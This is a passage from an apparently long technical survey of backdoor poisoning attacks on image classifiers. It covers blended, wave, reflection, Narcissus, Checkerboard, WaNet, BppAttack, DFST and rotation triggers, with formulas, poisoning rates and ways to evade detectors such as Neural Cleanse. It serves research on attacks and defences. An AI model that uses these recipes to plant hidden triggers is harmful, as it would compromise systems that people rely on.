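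These 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the data, which understates the attack. The dataset averages fewer than 470 images per person, so adding 115 would make them about a fifth of a typical person's class. Each training pass also drew the same number of images for every person, so the size of the whole dataset did little to reduce the effect of the poisoned images.

More poisoned images made the attack stronger. With 577 poisoned images and a training ratio of 0.02, the Hello Kitty pattern succeeded 99.9% of the time at a test ratio of 0.2. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.8% without poisoning, stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images, and fell to 95.6% in the worst case with 1,154. A pattern different from the one in the poisoned images never activated the backdoor.

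The Hello Kitty cartoon works at lower blend ratios than the noise pattern, but it is also easier to notice. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while Chen and colleagues found the noise hard to see. The better choice also depends on how the victim trains. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, an existing face network, 11 images with the noise pattern were enough for 99.9% success, but Hello Kitty needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%. They used the same blending to hide pictures of glasses in training photographs, so that a person could later activate the backdoor by wearing a real pair.

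### Faint in training, strong in use

In the last row of the table, the training images stay the same, and a stronger test pattern raises success from 1.8% to 97.4%. The attacker can therefore choose the training and test strengths separately. Someone may have time to inspect the training images, but a deployed system often has to classify an incoming image immediately, without human review. It therefore makes sense to poison with a faint trigger and attack with a strong one, as Turner and colleagues did with their corner patches. At a blend ratio of 0.02, the Hello Kitty pattern changes no pixel by more than about 5 levels out of 255, yet the network learned it well enough for a stronger version to activate the backdoor.

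A stronger trigger in training does not always help. With 577 poisoned images and a test ratio of 0.1, noise succeeded 28.0% of the time when the training ratio was 0.1, but only 6.8% of the time when it was 0.2. The network trained on the stronger pattern apparently needed a stronger pattern to respond.

An attacker may also want to weaken the trigger at test time to avoid detection. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, challenge the common belief that the trigger should be equally strong in training and at test time. In one of their examples, the attacker trains at full strength and attacks at 0.7 of that strength. The detection score of a defence called Scale-Up then falls from 0.96 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report that the attack still succeeds 91.62% of the time, compared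 with 99.65% at full strength. A strong test trigger is therefore the right choice unless the system checks its inputs, in which case a weaker one can be better.

### Waves and ramps with correct labels

Chen and colleagues changed the labels of their poisoned images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, kept the labels correct and added a fixed signal $v$ to some images of the target class, so that $T(x) = x + v$. Adding differs from blending in that it does not fade the original picture. For traffic signs they used a sine wave:

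$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the pixel's row, $j$ its column, $m$ the number of columns, $f$ the number of waves across the picture and $\Delta$ the height of each wave. The signal does not depend on the row, so it forms vertical stripes. With $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$ on an image 32 pixels wide, the brightness rises and falls by up to 20 levels about every five columns.

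For MNIST's handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp, $v(i,j) = j\Delta/m$, which brightens the image steadily from left to right. With $\Delta = 30$, each of the 28 columns is about one level brighter than the last. The digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a person overlooks such a gentle slope but a network can detect it easily. On traffic signs, the texture of the photograph hid the ramp, so they switched to a wave after confirming the problem in tests.

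As with clean-label patches, the network can classify the altered images by their content, without the signal. Barni and colleagues say the attacker wants the signal to be sufficient for the network to predict the target class, but not necessary. The network doesn't learn to use the signal if too few images carry it, but if too many do, it comes to depend on the signal and no longer recognises clean images of the class, as happened when Turner and colleagues put a patch on every image of their target class. But the attacker has to alter only one class and can decide later which other classes to attack.

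The next table shows how often the ramp turned other digits into the target digit. The strength in training was always 30.

| Target digit | 20% of class poisoned, test strength 30 | 20%, test strength 80 | 40%, test strength 30 | 40%, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 93% | 85% | 97% |
| 4 | 23% | 44% | 69% | 92% |
| 7 | 28% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | 67% | 89% | 91% | 99% |

The attack's success depends heavily on the target digit. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the ramp made the classifier mislabel other digits as the target more than three times as often when the target was 2 as when it was 4. Poisoning 40% closed most of that gap. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97%. The attack weakened quickly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned, which is about 1,200 images, or 2% of MNIST. Barni and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps the labels correct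 must poison roughly ten times as many images as one who changes them.

Barni and colleagues tested traffic signs using the 16 largest classes of GTSRB, poisoning 20% of the target class with $\Delta = 20$. For four target signs, the average success rate ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest trigger at test time and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These averages cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the rate over all classes must be lower. Poisoning a larger share of the target class barely helped. When the target was a speed-limit sign, the other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to attack, presumably because they already look like the target.

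One network can also hold two such backdoors. Barni and colleagues poisoned one class with a signal of six waves across the picture and another with a signal of three. At a test strength of 60, the six-wave signal led the network to choose its target class 90% of the time and the three-wave signal 67%, again over the seven easiest classes.

### Reflections as a disguise

Stripes look odd on a photograph of a road sign, even when they are faint. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, chose a trigger that people often see in real photographs: the reflection in a pane of glass. (They are a different team from the one behind *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*.) Their attack, Refool, adds a second picture $r$ after passing it through a filter $h$:

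$$T(x) = x + r \otimes h$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which spreads each pixel of $r$ over its neighbours according to $h$. Three versions of $h$ imitate different optical situations. If the reflection is in focus, $h$ only dims it, to between 5% and 40% of its brightness. If it is out of focus, $h$ blurs it. If the glass is thick, both surfaces reflect, and $h$ produces two copies a few pixels apart.

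Refool uses a set of reflections as triggers instead of a single fixed pattern. Liu and colleagues searched 5,000 ordinary photographs for the 200 that worked best as reflections. In each round, they added 200 candidates to training images, trained a network, and counted how many test images each reflection caused the network to classify as the target class. They kept the best ones for the next round and gave each untried photograph the median score so that it had a fair chance of selection. They ran this search only on GTSRB and reused the chosen reflections on four other datasets.

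With correct labels and 20% of the target class poisoned, Refool succeeded on 91.7% of GTSRB images and 82.1% of images from 12 ImageNet classes, compared with 73.3% and 63.8% for the sine wave. Refool's change to the picture is large by the usual measures, with an average PSNR of 25.0 and an average SSIM of 0.828 on GTSRB. Neither measure captures the disguise, which depends on viewers seeing the reflection and not finding it suspicious.

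Variety also makes the trigger harder to remove. Liu and colleagues gave the defender knowledge of each attack's trigger. Subtracting the known sine wave from the triggered images cut that attack's success rate from 73.3% to 17.3%, while a general tool for removing reflections cut Refool's only from 91.7% to 85.0%. The comparison is partly uneven because the defender had the exact wave but had to estimate the reflection. Refool also lasted longer when the researchers retrained the network's final layer on clean data. Its success rate was still above 60% after 15 passes, while the wave attack's fell to 25% after four.

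Liu and colleagues attacked with reflections from the same set of 200 that they had used for poisoning, so it is unclear whether a photograph taken through a shop window could activate the backdoor accidentally. If it could, ordinary use might expose the attack.

### Signals aimed at the target class

The cartoon, wave and reflection triggers have no special connection to the target class, so training has to create one. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) compares an arbitrary pattern with a universal perturbation. The arbitrary pattern raises one pixel in every 2-by-2 block by 10 levels. The universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class even before the backdoor is trained.

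To compute the pattern, the attacker needs images of one source class, such as no-entry signs, and a surrogate network, a stand-in for the victim's. The pattern starts at zero. For each image that the surrogate does not yet assign to the target class, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that would take it to the boundary of that class, adds this change to the pattern, and then clips the pattern so that no pixel changes by more than 10 levels. The final pattern only has to bring images closer to the target class, even if it does not fool the surrogate, because training on relabelled poisoned images teaches the victim's network to associate the pattern with that class.

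Liao and colleagues poisoned GTSRB with 4,000 relabelled images, about 1.9% of the training set, and assumed the attacker had no access to the victim's own data. The universal perturbation succeeded 88.1% of the time and the arbitrary pattern 22.0%. On MNIST, the arbitrary pattern achieved almost 100% success in getting a 0 classified as a 2, with ten poisoned digits and a change of a single brightness level. Blurring the test images cut the success of a weaker universal perturbation by 34.6% but barely affected the arbitrary pattern, perhaps because the arbitrary pattern only brightens pixels and so leaves a slight overall brightening after the blur.

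Narcissus applies the idea to correctly labelled images, which calls for a different direction. The poisoned images already belong to the target class, so there is no boundary to push them across. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead look for the pattern $\delta$ that makes images of the target class look even more typical of it:

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{target class}} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

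Here $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to 16 levels per pixel. If the target is "bird", the pattern adds the features that most strongly lead the surrogate to classify an image as a bird. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a direction towards the inside of the class, and argue that it depends mainly on the bird images and little on the boundaries with other classes. This would explain why the attacker needs real training data only from the target class. For CIFAR-10, they trained the surrogate on Tiny ImageNet pictures from unrelated classes and then for five passes on birds. The pattern also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures, with success rates from 82% to 100% over nine combinations.

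In Narcissus, the attacker adds the pattern to a few images of birds, the target class, and later triples its strength on the images that should activate the backdoor. With 25 poisoned images, 0.05% of CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues. A blended pattern succeeded 78.0% of the time with changed labels but only 1.4% with correct ones. To exceed 90% with correct labels, the blended pattern had to be added to 70% of the target class's training images, and accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%. On PubFig, a face dataset with 83 people, Narcissus succeeded 99.9% of the time with three poisoned photographs.

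This trigger is close to an adversarial pattern because it uses features that a clean network also responds to. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% on a clean CIFAR-10 network but do not specify which trigger they used.

The same closeness to real features helps Narcissus resist defences. *Neural Cleanse* flagged no class in the backdoored network, because the patterns it recovered for the other classes also covered the whole image. A more recent defence, I-BAU, alternates between searching for a trigger and retraining the network to ignore it. After some rounds it began to recover recognisable features of the classes, and accuracy on clean images fell before the backdoor was gone. A detector of fine-grained noise, however, caught every triggered image. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the pattern to smoother changes, the detector caught only 59%, but the attack then had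 to poison 0.8% of the training set to reach 90.3% success.

### A checkerboard derived from a formula

Narcissus requires a surrogate network and a lengthy optimisation. In May 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues showed in *Checkerboard* that an attacker needs neither. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker in a chessboard pattern, and they derive it mathematically, without using any images.

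The derivation starts from the idea that a trigger should stand out against the natural variation of pictures. Suppose a trigger shifts every image by 10 units along some direction. If images naturally spread over hundreds of units in that direction, the shift is lost among them. If they spread over only a few units, it is obvious. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures this. It takes the squared distance between the average clean image and the average triggered image along a direction, and divides it by the sum of the two groups' variances in that direction. For a fixed pattern $\delta$ of strength $\varepsilon$, the largest ratio over all directions is

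$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how their pixels vary together. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which images vary least.

The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a rough description of natural images: neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern $g$ in all three colour channels. The problem then becomes

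$$\max_{-1 \le g_i \le 1} \;\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

with positive constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$, where each pixel's neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right. A term in the first sum can be at most 4, when one neighbour is $+1$ and the other $-1$. A term in the second can be at most 1. On a chessboard every neighbour of a white square is black, so a checkerboard brings all the terms to their maximum at once:

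$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

Only the checkerboard with its colours swapped does equally well, and the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ make no difference. The attacker adds $\varepsilon g$ to a few images of the target class and clips the result to the valid range.

This proves only that the checkerboard is the most distinctive pattern under one assumption about images. Yang and colleagues tested separately whether a network would learn it best, by poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images with each of eight patterns at a strength of 10 levels.

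| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.2% |
| Computed from real image statistics, colours free to differ | 10.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Computed from real image statistics, same in all colours | 93.5% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The checkerboard ranked first, but other results in the table do not fit the theory. Distinctiveness in the pixels is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what a network will learn. The third pattern came from a search for the highest ratio using the actual covariance of the training images, with fewer constraints than the search for the seventh, yet the network hardly learned it. Requiring the same pattern in all colours accounted for most of the difference, and that restriction does not follow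 from the ratio. Horizontal and vertical stripes differ by 26 percentage points, although the theory treats them as equivalent on a square image.

Yang and colleagues then compared Checkerboard with earlier clean-label attacks, using the same number of poisoned images and the same strength in training and at test. Strength was limited to 10 levels for the two CIFAR datasets and 16 for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

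| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | ImageNet-100, 520 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 11.4% | 10.3% |
| COMBAT | 6.1% | 4.8% | 57.7% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | 96.4% | 83.8% |

Clean networks assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so nearly all of the trigger's success comes from the poisoning.

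Narcissus scores 0.5% here and 97.4% in its own paper, with almost the same number of poisoned images. Different conditions explain at least part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues allowed 16 levels in training and 48 at test, while this comparison allowed 10 at both and used a different target class. Raising the test strength to 15 levels increased Narcissus's score only to 1.0%. The sine wave was designed for more poisoned images, since Barni and colleagues poisoned at least a fifth of the target class. The comparison shows that Checkerboard works with much less poisoning and trigger strength than its predecessors need, but not that they fail when an attacker can poison more images or use a stronger trigger.

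Checkerboard needs far more poisoned images in some settings than in others. On CIFAR-10, one poisoned image gave a 74.4% success rate, which rose to 95.9% with a test strength of 15. On ImageNet-100, the 520 poisoned images are 0.4% of the data but 40% of the target class, and success fell to 59.2% when 460 were used. Transformers, a newer kind of network, were harder to attack when trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. On one of them, ViT-Small, 20 poisoned images gave a 35.8% success rate, and reaching 94.6% took 100 images and double the test strength.

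Defences that search the training data have little to detect when so few images are poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast, a pattern Wu and colleagues observed for most attacks on CIFAR-10. Under Checkerboard, the loss on poisoned images stayed at least as high as on clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time after the defence. The defence also failed against Narcissus in tests by Zeng and colleagues, where the 500 images it set aside as suspicious included none of the 25 poisoned ones.

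A defender who knows the trigger is a checkerboard can exploit its regularity. Yang and colleagues built a filter that estimates how much checkerboard an image contains and subtracts it. This cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 50.0%, but doubling the trigger's strength at test time brought it back to 89.2%. Blurring is simpler and worked better, because it averages each light pixel with its dark neighbours. A moderate blur reduced success to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to about 10% on ImageNet-100. An attacker who expects the blur can switch to 2-by-2 blocks, which survive it better but are harder for the network to learn. On CIFAR-10, that version needed 100 poisoned images instead of 20 and succeeded only 51% to 71% of the time. Doubling its strength at test time raised success above 98%.

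## Warping, colour quantization and other changes to existing pixels

A non-additive trigger moves, rounds or recolours the pixels already in the picture, instead of adding the same pattern, such as a sine wave or a checkerboard, to every picture. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) distinguishes triggers with a pattern fixed in advance, such as patches and added signals, from the general case, in which $T$ can be any operation on images.

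*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler criterion, that the difference $T(x)-x$ must vary with the image. This is too broad for the distinction here because it also admits a blended cartoon, whose change $\alpha(k-x)$ depends on the image. Applying the triggers to a plain grey image separates the two kinds better. A blended cartoon shows up as a cartoon and an added wave as stripes, but a warp leaves the image unchanged because it only replaces grey pixels with other grey pixels.

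### A warp of about a pixel

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the whole image very slightly. They argue that people quickly spot added content such as stripes or reflections but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which networks detect easily.

The attacker creates one warping field $M$ and uses it on every image. For each pixel of the new image, $M$ gives the horizontal and vertical distance to the place in the old image that supplies its colour. Building the field takes five steps:

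1. Lay a grid of $k \times k$ points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one per direction.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value, so that their average size is 1.
3. Multiply them by the strength $s$.
4. Interpolate smoothly between the grid points to get a shift for every pixel.
5. Clip the shifts so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.

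With $R$ for the random numbers, $\uparrow$ for the interpolation and $\phi$ for the clipping, this is

$$M = \phi\!\left(\uparrow\!\left(\frac{R}{\text{mean}\,|R|}\; s\right)\right)$$

Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, so 16 grid points and 32 random numbers define the whole trigger. The random numbers lie between −1 and 1 and have an average absolute value of about 0.5, so the second step roughly doubles them and the third halves them. If the unit is pixels, as the description of the resampling implies, a grid point shifts by an average of half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, and rarely by much more than one pixel in either direction. The average total shift is about three quarters of a pixel.

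Most of the new positions fall between pixels, so the attacker computes each new colour as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. At an edge where brightness drops from 200 to 100, a pixel that takes its colour from halfway across gets 150. In an area of uniform colour, the same shift has no effect. The changes therefore follow the edges in the picture and differ in every image, although $M$ stays the same.

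### Noise mode

At first, Nguyen and Tran followed the BadNets recipe but used warped images instead of patched ones. The networks had high benign accuracy and high attack success rates, but *Neural Cleanse* detected the backdoors. For the target class "airplane" in CIFAR-10, its search recovered a few scattered points, whereas on a clean network it recovered a large pattern shaped like an airplane.

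A few fixed points cannot reproduce a warp. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They do not identify these artefacts, but one plausible candidate is the faint smoothing from averaging neighbouring pixels.

Their remedy, noise mode, adds a third group of training images. Writing $W(x,M)$ for the image $x$ warped by $M$, the procedure treats each training image in one of three ways:

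$$(x,y) \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} (x,\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (W(x,M),\;t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (W(x,M+R'),\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

$R'$ is a fresh random shift between −1 and 1 for each pixel. Images in the third group undergo the same resampling, so they should contain similar artefacts, but they keep their true labels. The artefacts then no longer predict the target class, so the network has to use the smooth warp.

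With noise mode, the pattern *Neural Cleanse* recovered for "airplane" became large and resembled the one from a clean network, and the networks passed the test on all four datasets. This is good evidence that they had stopped relying on a few telltale pixels. It is less certain that they had learned one particular warp. The network gave 93.55% of the noise-mode test images their true label, but according to the formula, those images were warped with jittered copies of the attacker's warp. Nguyen and Tran do not report how the network responds to a different smooth warp of the same strength.

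With noise mode, the attack succeeded on 99.55% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and benign accuracy was 94.15%. Success rates on MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA ranged from 98.78% to 99.86%. Eight networks trained with different fields averaged 99.40% on CIFAR-10, so the choice of random numbers hardly mattered. In an all-to-all attack, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.36%.

With noise mode, the stated poisoning rate is misleading because it counts only the relabelled images. At a stated rate of 10%, the attacker warps 30% of the training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* ran WaNet at a poisoning rate of 50%, which left only 30% of the images unaltered.

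### People, screens and defences

Nguyen and Tran tested whether 40 people could spot the triggers after being told how each attack works. For each type of trigger, the participants saw 25 traffic signs from GTSRB and their triggered versions, and judged whether each image was genuine. They were wrong in 28.0% of their judgements for WaNet and in at most 7.7% for each of four earlier triggers: a patch, a blended image, the sine wave and Refool's reflections. Random guessing would give 50%, so the warp is hard to see but not invisible. The images that people caught most often included a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

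One test of whether the warp survives a camera used phone photographs of 50 clean and 50 triggered images displayed on a screen. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the triggered ones. The attacker had warped the digital files before they were displayed, so the test did not cover a real object in front of a camera.

The warp also defeats defences that depend on a compact or dominant trigger. STRIP overlays other pictures on the input, which breaks the warp, so the network's predictions vary as much as they do for a clean image. Heatmaps of the network's decisions show no suspicious patch. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, never lowered the attack's success rate much below benign accuracy.

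### Rounding the colours

BppAttack leaves every pixel in place and reduces the number of colours. A standard image stores each colour channel with 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. The attack keeps only $d$ bits and rounds each value to the nearest remaining level:

$$T(x) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\!\left(\dfrac{x}{255}\,(2^d-1)\right)}{2^d-1}\times 255$$

Wang, Zhai and Ma use $d=5$, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart. A pixel value of 200 becomes 197, because $200/255 \times 31 = 24.3$, which rounds to 24, and $24/31 \times 255 = 197.4$. Rounding alone never changes a value by more than about 4 on the 0–255 scale.

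Quantization can still produce visible bands in smooth areas such as sky, where a gentle gradient turns into steps. The attack hides them with Floyd-Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours not yet rounded. In an area with a uniform value of 200, rounding alone would make every pixel 197. With dithering, the accumulated error pushes about three pixels in ten up to the next level, 206, so the area keeps an average of 200.

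Such a small change is hard to teach. With ordinary training, the network learned an imprecise version of the trigger, and *Neural Cleanse* flagged the model, much as it had flagged the first WaNet networks. Wang, Zhai and Ma therefore use contrastive adversarial training. During training, they repeatedly search for small pixel changes that would push an image into the target class, and they teach the network not to confuse these negative examples with that class. This blocks shortcuts that resemble adversarial noise and leaves the colour rounding as the feature that predicts the target. A network trained this way passed the *Neural Cleanse* test. The method serves the same purpose as noise mode, but the attacker searches for the misleading examples instead of drawing them at random.

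BppAttack succeeded on 99.91% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 99.96% on GTSRB. Its benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a clean network. The attack worked with up to 6 bits per channel but weakened at 7, where the image is nearly identical to the original. Much of this performance comes from the training procedure. When Wang, Zhai and Ma used the same procedure with WaNet's warp as the trigger, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.35%.

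They also repeated the test with 40 people. Participants were wrong in 49.4% of their judgements on BppAttack, about the rate expected from guessing, and in 30.9% of those on WaNet. BppAttack is much easier for a computer to detect, because images rarely have only 32 distinct values in each channel and the values are simple to count. Wang, Zhai and Ma acknowledge that a defence could detect the attack by checking colour depth.

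### A sunset as a trigger

DFST, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, changes the style of the whole picture so that it looks as if it was taken at sunset. The trigger function is a CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One part turns ordinary images into sunset images, another turns them back, and training requires the round trip to return roughly the original picture. Training used 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the images from each class, and took about five hours.

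Here too, the network first learned something simpler than the attacker intended. After ordinary poisoning, a filter that merely tinted images purple also activated the backdoor, and a scanner called ABS could recover that filter from the network. Cheng and colleagues removed such shortcuts by what they call controlled detoxification:

1. Find the neurons that respond very differently to an image and its sunset version.
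2. Train a small network to alter clean images so that they excite those neurons and receive the target label, while the pictures change as little as possible.
3. Add these altered images to the training data with their true labels and retrain.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more simple shortcuts.

In the paper's example, the first two rounds mainly removed colour filters, and the third produced more complex features. The backdoor came to depend on fewer strongly affected neurons, especially in the early layers. ABS, *Neural Cleanse* and a third scanner failed to detect the backdoor in the final networks.

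The attack succeeded on 98% to 99% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 99% of ImageNet images, with only 200 test images in each experiment. On a face dataset the rate was 85% or 92%, depending on the network. The sunset style changes images a lot, though. Clean CIFAR-10 networks with about 92% accuracy correctly classified only 55% to 61% of the sunset images. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the absence of sunsets in the training data, and argue that the images look more natural than those with patches or reflections. A person may well accept a sunset image seen on its own, but will notice the change at once if they can compare it with the original.

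### When the attacker can only supply data

All three attacks assume that the attacker controls training, but they depend on that control to different degrees. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) notes that WaNet changes only the training images, not the loss function or the training schedule. An attacker who can change only the data can prepare the warped images, including the noise-mode ones, in advance. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran WaNet with a 5% poisoning rate and measured success rates of 96.81% on CIFAR-10 but only 67.66% on GTSRB. The original WaNet paper reported 98.78% on GTSRB with a 10% poisoning rate.

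Larger images caused more trouble. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* used a 30-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide and omitted noise mode. With $s = 1$, twice the usual strength, success depended on the size of the grid:

| Grid size $k$ | 4 | 32 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6.87% | 14.98% | 91.69% | 96.22% |

A shift of about a pixel is much smaller relative to a 224-pixel image than to a 32-pixel one, which may explain the failure at $k=4$. The setting that worked best has 224 grid points along each side, which gives every pixel its own random shift, so it finely scrambles the image rather than smoothly bending it. Turning on noise mode at that setting cut the success rate from 96.22% to 31.72%. This would make sense if the network had been relying on the scramble, because noise mode adds another scramble and keeps the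 true label.

BppAttack depends much more on its training procedure. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed both the special training and the false labels, poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10 (a quarter of the target class), and measured a success rate of 8.2%. Even the full attack reached only 12.5% in their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the 69.5% that Tajalli and colleagues measured at a 2% poisoning rate.

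The trigger can work with clean labels and data alone if the attacker makes it stronger. The human eye is less sensitive to blue than to green, so Wu, Sun and colleagues reduced the blue channel to 8 levels, red to 24 and green to 48. That version succeeded 76.6% of the time at the same poisoning rate. Coarse rounding in the red channel alone succeeded 84.1% of the time, but they considered it too visible.

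The choice of images to poison mattered at least as much. At a 1% poisoning rate, the uneven version succeeded 1.16% of the time when the poisoned images were chosen at random, and 83.88% of the time when they were images that had been hard for a network to classify in a trial run. Hard images help for the same reason that deliberately weakened images do in the label-consistent attack.

For DFST, control over training mainly affects what the network learns. The success rates that Cheng and colleagues report come from the first round, which is ordinary data poisoning, and they changed little during detoxification. An attacker who controls only the data could therefore expect a working backdoor, but it would respond to a purple tint, making it easier for a scanner to find.

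Tajalli and colleagues ran all three attacks on a ResNet-18 at two poisoning rates. The lower rate was 0.3%, except for WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10, where it was 2%.

| Attack and rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, 5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| WaNet, lower | 95.3% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack, 5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 73.6% |
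| BppAttack, lower | 69.5% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| DFST, 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| DFST, lower | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The more these attacks change the image, the less poisoning they need. DFST alters images heavily and needs little poisoning. BppAttack and WaNet leave some of the smallest traces, and both weaken when poisoned examples are scarce. BppAttack then fails on the two datasets with larger images.

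### Rotation, the hard case

Nguyen and Tran considered simpler geometric changes, such as rotating the picture, but rejected them. Cameras produce these changes all the time, so a rotated photograph can be identical to an unmodified photograph of the same scene taken from another position. Unmodified photographs might therefore activate the trigger, and the training data would also contain correctly labelled examples of it.

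Two papers from 2022 used rotation as a trigger, and both attacks require only poisoning the training data. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that a large rotation is rare enough to serve as a trigger, since few stop signs in a training set are tilted 45 degrees. They rotated some training images by a fixed angle and relabelled them. Rotating a square image leaves black triangles in the corners, which a network could learn as the trigger instead of the rotation, so they started from larger crops that filled the corners with real background.

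With four rotated stop signs in the GTSRB training set (0.01% of the data), the network labelled 69% of stop signs rotated by 45 degrees as 20 km/h speed limits. With about 20 such images, this rose to 90%. A trigger meant to work on signs of every class needed a poisoning rate of 3% to reach 89%. Benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case.

The results at smaller angles support part of the objection by Nguyen and Tran. At 15 degrees, the attack on all classes succeeded 72% of the time at the 3% rate and 32% of the time at the 0.3% rate. At 45 degrees, it succeeded 62% of the time at the 0.3% rate. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that many ordinary signs are already slightly tilted, so the network cannot separate them cleanly from the triggered ones.

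A rotation trigger also works at angles close to the one used for poisoning. A network poisoned with signs at 30 degrees gave the target label at least half the time for any angle between about 25 and 45 degrees. This helps an attacker who cannot position a sign exactly, but it also means that a sign tilted by accident could set off the backdoor. In a test with a real stop sign, a network poisoned with about 20 digitally rotated images gave the attacker's label to 94% of photographs with the sign at 45 degrees and 52% with it at 15 degrees. The background in these photographs was upright, so the network had learned to respond to the angle of the sign itself.

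Xu and colleagues dealt with the overlap at small angles in the same way that noise mode does. They rotated 5% of the training images by 16 degrees and relabelled them, then rotated all the others by random angles of up to 10 degrees either way and kept their labels. The success rate was 99.70% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on GTSRB. Shifting images sideways by 6 pixels worked equally well when the other images moved by up to 3. However, the attacker has to alter almost the whole training set, and the rotation trigger lowered benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.26% to 90.35%. Xu and colleagues do not mention filling the corners, so the black triangles that rotation leaves there may account for some of the success.

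One defence is to rotate the training images at random, so that the angle no longer predicts the label. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way cut the all-class attack's success rate to below 1% for triggers of 15, 30 and 45 degrees, but left it at 74% for a 90-degree trigger. With the 30-degree trigger, the backdoor now worked best at angles between 65 and 80 degrees, with a success rate of up to about 60%. The defence had rotated the poisoned images too, spreading them from −15 to 75 degrees, while the clean images covered only −45 to 45, so almost every training image above 45 degrees was poisoned.

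Rotating training images through the full circle removed the backdoor at every angle. Wu, Wang and colleagues warn that this usually lowers benign accuracy, particularly for traffic signs, because rotation can turn a left arrow into a right arrow. This dependence on orientation also limits the attacker. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CIS-BA* that few kinds of object can be rotated like this in the real world.

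## Triggers in the frequency domain

A trigger that people overlook in an image can stand out in its frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross it once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Photographs contain very little of the finest waves, while patches, stripes and checkerboards contain a lot. In 2021 researchers built a detector that uses this difference, and attackers responded by choosing more carefully which waves to alter.

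### An image as a sum of waves

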